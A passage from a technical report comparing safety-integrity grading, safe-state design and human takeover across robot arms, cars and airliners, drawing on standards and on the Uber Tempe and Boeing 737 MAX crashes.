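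They gave up the separate guard as the basic picture. No guard can simply switch off a car's steering at 120 km/h, so the steering system has to be safe in itself. ISO 26262 calls such a system an "item". The grade no longer comes from comparing an accident rate with a tolerable one either. Analysts rate three factors instead:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
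- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how common the driving situation is. E2 means less than 1% of driving time, and E4 means more than 10%.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, through C2, at least 90%, to C3, fewer than 90%.

The standard contains a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary good engineering is enough. If any factor is zero, the hazard needs no ASIL.

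Van Eikema Hommes works through the case of a driver who leaves a motorway with adaptive cruise control on. The exit ramp curves so tightly that the radar loses the car ahead, and the cruise control may fail to slow down. The possible crash is rated S3, and driving on exit ramps is rated E2. The standard's examples rate the loss of a driver-assistance system as C0 or C1, because the driver can brake. Even with C1 the total is 6, so a potentially fatal hazard is rated QM. Van Eikema Hommes could not tell what evidence supported this confidence in drivers, and pointed to problems in aircraft cockpits where pilots and automation share responsibility.

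The final grade could be higher than in this example, because analysts must use the worst grade from all relevant driving situations. A radar that cannot detect objects round a bend is working as designed, and carmakers would now deal with that limitation under ISO 21448. But the arithmetic would be the same if the radar had broken down.

The controllability rating is also hard to support with data. A reliable rating would require testing each new design with a representative sample of drivers, because people react differently to different warnings and controls. Engineers assign the ASIL early, before they have settled those design details, so they often have to estimate controllability. Van Eikema Hommes considers grading by severity alone the most cautious approach when valid statistics are missing. Some in the industry object that this would make cars more expensive, while others expect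 mass production to absorb the cost.

### The grade without a driver

ISO 26262's controllability rating counts the reactions of anyone involved, including passengers and people near the vehicle. A driverless car therefore does not automatically get the worst rating, since a pedestrian may be able to jump clear. In most cases, though, the rating depends on the driver. The table shows what happens if nobody can react in time. The first row uses Van Eikema Hommes's ratings, with C1 for the driver. The second uses a hazard from Quéré and Baufreton, who describe controllability in that case as the driver's ability to stop in a safe place. The ratings in the second and third rows are illustrative.

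| Hazard | With a driver | With nobody able to react |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control does not slow down on an exit ramp | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, QM | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, ASIL B |
| Headlights go out on an unlit road | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, ASIL B | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, ASIL C |
| Steering turns hard to one side at speed | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, ASIL D | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, ASIL D |

Ratings change most for hazards that engineers used to rely on the driver to control. The steering failure stays at ASIL D because engineers could not have relied on a driver to correct it. Other ratings may change too. For example, a driverless car that uses lasers to find its way might hardly need headlights for that purpose, although other road users would still need them to see the car.

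A developer could argue that a car deserves a better controllability rating because it slows down and pulls over by itself when its headlights fail. That automatic response would then be a safety function and need its own automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which a human driver never needed.

Rating everything C3 is simpler and more cautious, but it does not replace a driver's ability to deal with dangers that no analyst listed, such as a flooded road or smoke from the bonnet. A higher ASIL makes the steering computer more dependable, but it does not enable the car to detect those dangers.

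### Aviation grades the consequence

Aviation's software standard, DO-178, was first published in 1982, well before IEC 61508. The current version is DO-178C, and a companion document, ARP4754, covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. Engineers classify a function's failure by its outcome for the aircraft, which can be catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. These classes lead to design assurance levels (DALs) from A down to E.

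The pilots affect the grade here, even though exposure and controllability are not separate factors. Van Eikema Hommes notes that DO-178C mentions the flight crew when it describes the severity classes. A failure the crew can manage with some extra work therefore ranks below one they cannot. Anyone who wanted to fly an airliner without pilots would have to review those classes, just as a maker of driverless cars has to review controllability.

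The target for each kind of catastrophic failure is no more than about one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Engineers must also show that a catastrophe would require a minimum number of independent faults to occur together, so that no single fault can cause one. Quéré and Baufreton link DAL A to 10⁻⁹ only approximately, because that figure applies to the aircraft's function and not to the software. DO-178C does not accept reliability calculations for software. Its higher levels require more thorough testing and more independent checking. The French working group judged that DAL B takes about as much effort as DAL A, and that both take far more than C.

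Approval also works differently in aviation. IEC promotes a large market in sensors, controllers and other parts that conform to IEC 61508 and can go into many kinds of product. Aviation authorities accept software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or propeller, so a SIL certificate would not be enough to put a component into an airliner.

### One failure, three grades

Suppose a powered joint in a robot arm, a car's steering or an airliner's rudder swings hard to one side without a command.

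Robot makers normally use machinery standards, but the general method from IEC 61508 also works for the arm. In this example, the arm runs around the clock and its controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If a worker is within reach half the time and any such failure would kill them, there would be one death about every 23 years. If the company tolerates one death in 10,000 years, a separate system that cuts the power has to reduce the risk by a factor of about 440, which is SIL 2.

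Without that separate system, safety depends on the controller alone. Only half of the controller's dangerous failures would kill someone, so it can have at most two in 10,000 years. That is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3. The arm, the worker and the tolerable risk are the same as before, but the level differs because the safety function has moved to the controller.

The car's steering failure is rated ASIL D, and the usual target for that grade in ISO 26262 is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. The target is 10⁻⁷ for ASIL B and C, and ASIL A has no target. If the airliner's pilots cannot recover from the rudder's movement, the failure is catastrophic, so the rudder's control function is DAL A.

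| | Robot arm | Car steering | Airliner rudder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | SIL 2 with a separate guard, SIL 3 without | ASIL D | DAL A |
| Target | 1 missed response in about 440, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| What the target counts | Failures of the guard or of the controller | Random hardware failures in one car | Loss of control of the aircraft through any combination of faults that engineers can quantify |
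| What would lower the grade | Fewer people nearby, other protection, a higher tolerable risk | A rarer situation, people who can react | A milder outcome |

The hourly figures in the second row mean little without the size of the fleet, the number of people at risk and the number of dangerous functions, so they don't show that aviation is ten times as strict as the car industry. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, could have three such steering failures a year and still meet their target. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one such rudder failure in about 330 years. But an airliner may carry hundreds of people, and it has many possible catastrophic failures, each with its own allowance. The guard's figure can be converted to an hourly rate only if someone specifies how often the guard has to act.

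The rates also leave out software mistakes, which could easily cause the joint to swing. If all three machines ran the same faulty program, they could all still meet their targets.

### What comparisons of the standards found

The French working group, whose members came from companies including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Alstom, has compared such standards for years. *Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains* (Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues, 2012) was an early result. By 2017 the group had covered aviation, industrial processes, cars, nuclear power, railways and space.

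In all six domains, engineers assign a level that depends at least on the worst consequence of a failure, and higher levels require stricter work. All six also emphasise independence, so that one fault does not disable both a function and its backup. According to an earlier paper from the same line of work, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Uncontrolled Rise Of Functional Safety Standards*, none of the six accepts a calculated probability of software failure.

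In cars, each safety requirement has its own safety level, so one computer can contain software at several levels. In the other domains, all the software on a computer normally has the same level. Under ISO 26262, developers supply the same documents for review from ASIL A to D but use more rigorous methods at higher levels. Under DO-178C, a higher level adds objectives and activities, but developers remain largely free to choose their methods.

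Quéré and Baufreton therefore report no agreed conversion between the top levels. They thought the levels could be compared qualitatively across industrial automation, cars, nuclear power and railways, whose standards all prescribe methods. They left open whether those levels are numerically equivalent and whether any of them matches DAL A. The group expected companies to share safety analysis tools across domains, but not to reuse whole systems on a large scale.

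To help improve the safety of car electronics, Van Eikema Hommes compared six documents on 11 points: ISO 26262, DO-178C, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, the US federal safety standards for motor vehicles, and two sets of rules for car software. ISO 26262, DO-178C and the military standard grade risk explicitly. Severity is the only factor that all three use for whatever hardware or software they cover. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk", a term that Van Eikema Hommes thinks standards could define more precisely for cars. Human factors appear throughout the military standard but in only two places in ISO 26262.

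ISO 26262 and DO-178C also share the weakness of concentrating on software that departs from what its developers intended or specified. Research that Van Eikema Hommes cites attributes most software-related accidents instead to missing or mistaken requirements. For example, if nobody specified that a driverless taxi must make way for fire engines, its software could pass every ASIL D check and still block one.

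### Do these standards prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that these standards make systems safer. The IEC's overview relies on a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was poor specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, installation in 6%, later changes in 20%, and operation and maintenance in 15%. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents therefore stemmed mainly from faults introduced before the system went into service.

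These figures are a good reason to manage the whole lifecycle, because testing a finished product against a bad specification will not reveal that the specification is bad. But the study did not compare plants that followed IEC 61508 with plants that did not, so it does not show that the standard reduced accidents.

Quéré and Baufreton acknowledge that experts have long debated whether software safety standards work. Most requirements concern things an assessor can check but that relate only indirectly to safety, such as whether someone reviewed a document or how much of a program the tests covered. Ward (2024), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, a presentation from the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, complains of "tick box" attitudes to ISO 26262 and of people who quote an ASIL without its context.

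Better evidence would be hard to collect because when a whole industry adopts a standard, no similar group remains for comparison, and catastrophic failures are too rare for useful statistics. DO-178C contributes to airlines' excellent safety record, but so do training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation. US federal motor vehicle standards are easier to evaluate. Regulators base them on crash data and specify tests for the finished vehicle or its equipment, so they can check later whether the crashes each standard targets became rarer.

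### New editions and the arrival of AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of its replacement, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition has more detailed requirements for the competence of staff and the independence of assessors. Its scope now mentions AI, human factors and security, but its requirements on them apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to guidance elsewhere. It will therefore still not specify how an operator should be able to intervene.

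ISO 26262 is about a year behind. A 12-week ballot on a draft of its third edition opened on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026). The 2018 edition applies until the third is published, which Ward expected in late 2027. Ward also describes a problem with defining the "item", which used to be something like the brakes or the steering. In newer cars a few central computers run many functions, so engineers first have to decide where the item ends. Calvert's principle of an integrated system leaves developers with the same decision.

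IEC's 2025 draft divides AI software into three classes and refers readers to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, for details. Developers can assess Class I software with existing safety standards, and the draft covers this class by itself. Class II software requires additional methods, and the draft covers it in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Nobody has yet identified adequate methods for Class III software, which is outside the draft's scope, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL.

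That specification is not finished. The comment period for a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The specification is general in the same way as IEC 61508, since engineers are to use it together with the safety standards that apply to their product. The car industry is also preparing its own documents. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two documents on AI in road vehicles, one for definitions and one for general requirements. EASA is writing separate AI rules for aviation.

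TS 22440 also covers an older solution. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the first part includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. This is the same approach as the guard at the chemical plant. It allows engineers to leave the AI largely unassessed, provided that a simpler system can recognise danger in time and has a safe action to take.

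## What can each machine safely do when its control fails?

Under general safety standards, a machine should go to a safe state after a failure, and the standards mostly assume that it can. A robot arm can usually do so by stopping, but a car may stop somewhere dangerous, and an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a reference page from a Danish maker of robot arms, summarises them:

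- Category 0: the power goes off at once.
- Category 1: the robot stops under control, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the robot stops under control, and the power stays on.

A category 0 stop relies on very few parts that might have failed. However, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but needs the controller and motors to keep working a moment longer. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. Category 2 is useful when losing power would cause a problem, such as a gripper dropping its load.

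Even a category 0 stop takes time. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, part of the manual for an arm that lifts 6 kg, describes a test in which the arm is stretched out horizontally, carries its full load and turns at 180° a second. If an arm at that speed slowed evenly and stopped in half a second, the joint would turn another 45° and a gripper 1 metre from the joint would travel almost 80 cm. Once the arm stops, the brakes can hold it still without a computer or a power supply.

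### How long the backup has to last

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds and v²/2a metres. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 4 m/s², that is 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres. If the main computer fails, another onboard system must keep the brakes, and probably the steering, working for that long.

An airliner's safe state is on the ground at an airport. Regulators approve twin-engine airliners for routes that take them up to a set flying time, on one engine, from the nearest suitable airport. An aircraft approved for 180 minutes may have to fly for three hours on one engine, so its flight controls and electricity supply must also last that long.

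The table compares the three machines, assuming each depends on a single backup that fails at random, on average once in 50,000 hours. The arm's stopping time, the airliner's speed and the failure rate are illustrative.

| | Fixed robot arm | Car braking in its lane | Twin-engine airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the safe state | 0.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | Up to 3 hours |
| Distance covered | 0.8 m at the gripper | 112.5 m | 2,100 km at 700 km/h |
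| Chance that the backup fails on the way | 1 in 360 million | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 17,000 |

The backup has the same failure rate in all three columns, but it is 1,440 times as likely to fail in the airliner as in the car because it has to work 1,440 times as long.

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for redundancy. If two identical units share a job, each fails λ times an hour, and the machine needs T hours to reach safety after losing one, it will lose both about 2λ²T times an hour. Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure is about 10⁻⁹ an hour. If each engine failed 2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, an airliner that was always three hours from an airport would lose both at a rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, which misses the target. With the same engines, an aircraft that stayed within an hour of an airport would meet it, at 0.8 × 10⁻⁹.

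This formula assumes that the two failures are independent, but contaminated fuel can stop both engines, and one programming mistake can stop both computers. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites a lesson from nuclear power, where adding more units made failure extremely unlikely only if the units also differed from one another. For example, an emergency power system might combine diesel generators of different designs.

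The time a car needs depends on where it stops, and reaching a safer place means relying on a damaged car for longer. To reach the hard shoulder, the car has to see and steer as well as brake. Crawling 5 km to the next exit at 10 m/s takes more than eight minutes, and the chance of the backup failing on the way rises to 1 in 360,000.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it can stop working without causing danger, and fail-operational if it can carry on. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that publications about cars often use these terms without defining them, or define them in conflicting ways. They define the terms by whether the machine is still safe after a fault, whether it still does its job, and how well it does so compared with a fault-free machine.

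| Term | Still safe? | Still doing its job? |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, at full performance |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, at reduced performance |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No, it has moved to a defined condition |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Irrelevant |

Stolte and colleagues illustrate the terms with a car that has two electric steering motors and no mechanical link to a steering wheel. If a fault makes one motor stop steering without resisting movement, that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the steering force the car is supposed to have, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

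Each label applies to a particular part and a particular combination of faults. To call a whole car fail-operational, its makers would have to know every possible combination of faults, which Stolte and colleagues call challenging "to say the least".

By these definitions, a robot arm that brakes when it loses power is fail-safe. An airliner flying on one engine is fail-degraded, since it has less thrust than normal. A robotaxi with a damaged sensor could be fail-degraded while it pulls over and fail-safe once it has parked somewhere acceptable.

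A law could not simply require every machine to be "fail-safe", because the word means different things in different fields. Stolte and colleagues report that NASA's definition allows a fail-safe system to keep controlling an operation after a failure, and that two other researchers use the word for a system designed not to fail at all.

### When stopping a car does harm

Carmakers design driverless cars to stop in a minimal risk condition (MRC) when the cars cannot continue a trip. ISO 21448 treats an MRC as equivalent to a safe state. But ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, separates the two, so a car can reach an MRC and still pose too much risk. Stolte and colleagues adopt this second view, which fits the evidence better.

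One danger of braking as hard as possible, a car's nearest equivalent to a robot's category 0 stop, is that the vehicle behind could hit it. Suppose a second car follows 30 metres behind at the same 30 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind must brake at about 4.6 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is feasible. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres usually manage even on a dry road.

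In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study in which several of them simulated this situation on a city street. They found that braking in a straight line could be unsafe even at rates typical of human drivers.

A stopped car can obstruct traffic and emergency crews even when it hasn't crashed. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents from news reports, public hearings and city records. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In 2024, several cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over because of severe weather, as their designers intended, but partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting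 and obstructed an ambulance crew until responders steered it away by hand.

These cases show a weakness in assessing one car at a time, since the North Beach cars were a problem partly because there were ten of them. They are not evidence that driverless cars should stop less, because a list of bad stops leaves out how often stopping prevents a crash.

In the most serious case, a car moved after it had stopped. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. The next month Cruise recalled the software so that its cars would stay where they were after certain crashes.

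Tandon and colleagues include this accident in their table of stopping incidents, but it is evidence against automatically pulling over to the kerb. Pulling over is normally better than blocking a lane, and would have been sensible after a minor side impact. With a person under the car, staying still was the least risky action, but the software did not recognise that.

### Robots that fall over

Standing still is also not enough for a robot that has to balance. If a rigid figure with its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground leans 5° and nothing corrects it, it tips to 45° in about a second. A humanoid robot that loses power may also buckle at the knees and could hit anyone standing next to it.

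*Built for the Real World* describes how Agility Robotics first relied on a remote emergency stop for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, and then added a safety controller separate from the robot. Digit fell when it had trouble communicating with that controller, so the safety device had created a new risk. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which let Digit come to a controlled stop before losing power. Even so, the Digits it had deployed up to then worked behind barriers.

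Digit 5, which Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. When its sensors detect someone, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Sitting is a sensible safe state for a legged machine because a seated robot has much less far to fall. But Digit needs power, working joints and a working controller to sit down, and a category 0 stop would take those away. Like an airliner and unlike a robot arm, it has to keep operating for a few seconds to reach a safe state.

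Standards for humanoid robots are not finished. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* suggests that these standards should at least match those for stationary and simpler mobile robots. That is reasonable for most hazards, but always requiring power to be off after an emergency stop could make a humanoid less safe.

The main international effort is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A separate part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

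China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Under one of them, a robot must update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. An expert who helped draft the standards told the newspaper that below this rate a humanoid can barely move. The requirement concerns normal operation, but it also indicates how little time a balancing robot has once its controller fails.

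### Leaving the minimal risk condition

A robot arm can stay switched off until a technician arrives, but a car stopped in a motorway lane cannot wait safely for long. Kröger and Brettin argue that regulators and standards bodies have concentrated on getting a car into a minimal risk condition (MRC) and neglected how to get it out. EU rules let the car leave the MRC only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the MRC is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for a car whose fault persists.

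They list nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might stop, in three groups: failures and disruptions while it is driving within its intended conditions, reaching the limits of those conditions, and events that its designers did not consider. The remote operator may leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic or have it limp to a better place. The best choice depends on where and why the car stopped. A car that stopped on the hard shoulder because of heavy rain can perhaps continue when the rain ends, although rejoining fast traffic may be riskier than waiting. There is a strong reason to move a car that has broken down in a motorway lane, but it might swerve into the next lane or lose its radio link on the way.

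Kröger and Brettin explored these choices in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight experts and drew decision trees for five of the causes. In most cases, the car could reach an MRC safely. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or in conditions it was not designed for. The trees contain yes-or-no questions without probabilities, so they do not show how often each outcome would occur.

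In the worst cases, both staying and moving pose an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest avoiding some of these cases by restricting where the car may drive. If a car could not stop safely on a stretch of road, it should not drive there, even if it can handle the road when everything works.

### Remote driving when the link fails

Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote driving. In their example, an automated car reaches roadworks that it cannot handle, and a remote driver steers it through over a mobile network. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and the automated driving system may not be able to take over because it was not designed to work there.

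Companies can add a second network connection, but they do not control the phone masts or how busy the network is. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the car could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. They would prefer a dedicated onboard system to do this. ISO 23793-1, a standard on such manoeuvres, instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system.

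The proposal removes the need to prove that a mobile network is almost perfectly reliable. But it would also limit remote drivers' ability to take a car where its automation cannot go, which is one of the main attractions of remote driving. A hard engineering problem also remains, because the dedicated system must be able to stop the car safely among roadworks that the main system could not handle. Brettin and colleagues do not design the dedicated system, and they support their concept with a worked example rather than a road trial.

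### Is "the least risky condition available" a better rule?

A general rule could require machines to reach the least risky condition available instead of a safe state, since a safe state does not always exist. This works for every machine discussed here: a robot arm brakes, a humanoid sits down, a car pulls over and an airliner diverts.

Some option is always the least risky, however bad it is, so a car that halts in the fast lane because its designers gave it no alternative would comply with the rule. The rule also depends on what the machine can detect, as the Cruise accident showed, and on whose risk counts. SAE International defines an MRC in terms of reducing crash risk, so a car could satisfy that definition while delaying an ambulance.

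A stricter rule would allow a machine to operate only where it could still reach an acceptable condition after a failure. Aviation authorities already apply this rule when they limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. Kröger and Brettin want a similar rule for automated cars, and Brettin and colleagues want one for remote driving. Agility Robotics applied the same reasoning when it kept its earlier robots behind barriers. This rule can prohibit a flight route, a stretch of road or a factory layout before anyone gets hurt, unlike the instruction to choose the least bad option.

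The stricter rule can be worded the same way for aircraft, cars and robots, but an inspector could not apply it until each domain specified which failures to plan for, how long the backup must last and how much risk is acceptable at the end. Road regulators would also have to say who may move a stopped car and on what evidence. No plan can cover every failure. If an airliner loses both engines over an ocean, the pilots can only look for the least risky place to come down.

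## How much can a human supervisor do in each domain?

When a machine cannot reach a safe state by itself, its designers often rely on a person to take over. A brake pedal or an override switch makes this possible, but the person must also notice the problem, work out what to do and do it before anyone gets hurt. A rule that a human must be able to intervene therefore does not guarantee that they will do so in time.

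### Why automation makes the supervisor's job harder

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this makes the operator more important and the job harder to do well. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Manual skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer do this work, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet they take over only when something has gone wrong, when the task needs more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but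 an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can, the person also cannot check those decisions as they happen.

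Bainbridge argues from earlier research rather than an experiment, and her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If a fault leaves several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the plant down. If it leaves only seconds, the response must be automatic. Where engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. For faults in between, operators can gain time with well-practised reactions, but they need frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

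*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields and found that the problems described in *Ironies of Automation* remained, despite faster and more reliable technology. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, can also make a problem worse.

### How quickly drivers take over

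Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals while the car drives itself. When an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. Only five of the studies used a real car.

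The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. A car at 108 km/h covers about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than this spread suggests, because it is a spread of averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some people took much longer than the mean, and that crashes come from such outliers.

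Part of the range reflects how much time the drivers had. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. More worryingly, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were a full second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. In a real emergency, most drivers would be taking over for the first time.

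A driver can take over from automation quickly and still respond poorly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering and to moderately more crashes. This does not prove that faster takeovers cause crashes, since the most dangerous situations would produce both.

Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. To give a 10-second warning at 108 km/h, a car must recognise a problem 300 metres ahead. It should not count on a distracted driver unless it can do this, and if it can, it may be able to slow down by itself.

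### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee in the driver's seat could have braked or steered at any moment, so the car satisfied the rule that a human must be able to intervene. The table follows the reconstruction in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

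| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian, but never identifies her as one, and ignores her earlier positions each time it reclassifies her |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a crash is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator act |
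| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, but the software does not brake hard, because braking could no longer prevent the crash |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover time in the experiments, 2.72 seconds, is within that range. An attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but the margin was small for a system that relied on the operator for emergency braking.

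Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB notes that people get worse at spotting failures as failures become rarer.

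The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this is inconsistent because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the route 72 times without incident. He is right that attention lapses in such a job, but the operator also chose to stream a television show. Uber could have anticipated both problems, and it later addressed them. It put a second operator back in the car, installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

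Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires someone who understands the system and is accountable for it, but the operator held criminally accountable had not decided how the car would brake.

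### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, but designers can still expect too much of them. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

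Here too the pilots could intervene, using switches on the control wheel to counter MCAS and two other switches to cut it off. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise an unwanted command and correct it immediately. ThePrint puts this at one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and stop MCAS. The crew that crashed countered more than 20 nose-down commands in about six minutes without working out what was causing them.

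Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but only to the movement of the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that MCAS controlled. On the accident flights, the false readings also made the captain's control column shake, the warning for a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not examined how all these warnings together would affect a crew's choice of procedure. Boeing's engineers also did not consider repeated false activations of MCAS, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

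The Ethiopian crew found the cut-off switches. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that someone later turned the switches back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

The assumption about pilots also affected how carefully Boeing checked the design, because in aviation, failures that a crew can manage get a lower severity rating. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the design's flaws. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds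 to respond and called the result catastrophic.

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing to make these assumptions. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for checking them. Any regulator that counts a human response as a safeguard needs such methods too, because an untested assumption about reaction time can make a dangerous design look acceptable.

### One pilot awake and one asleep

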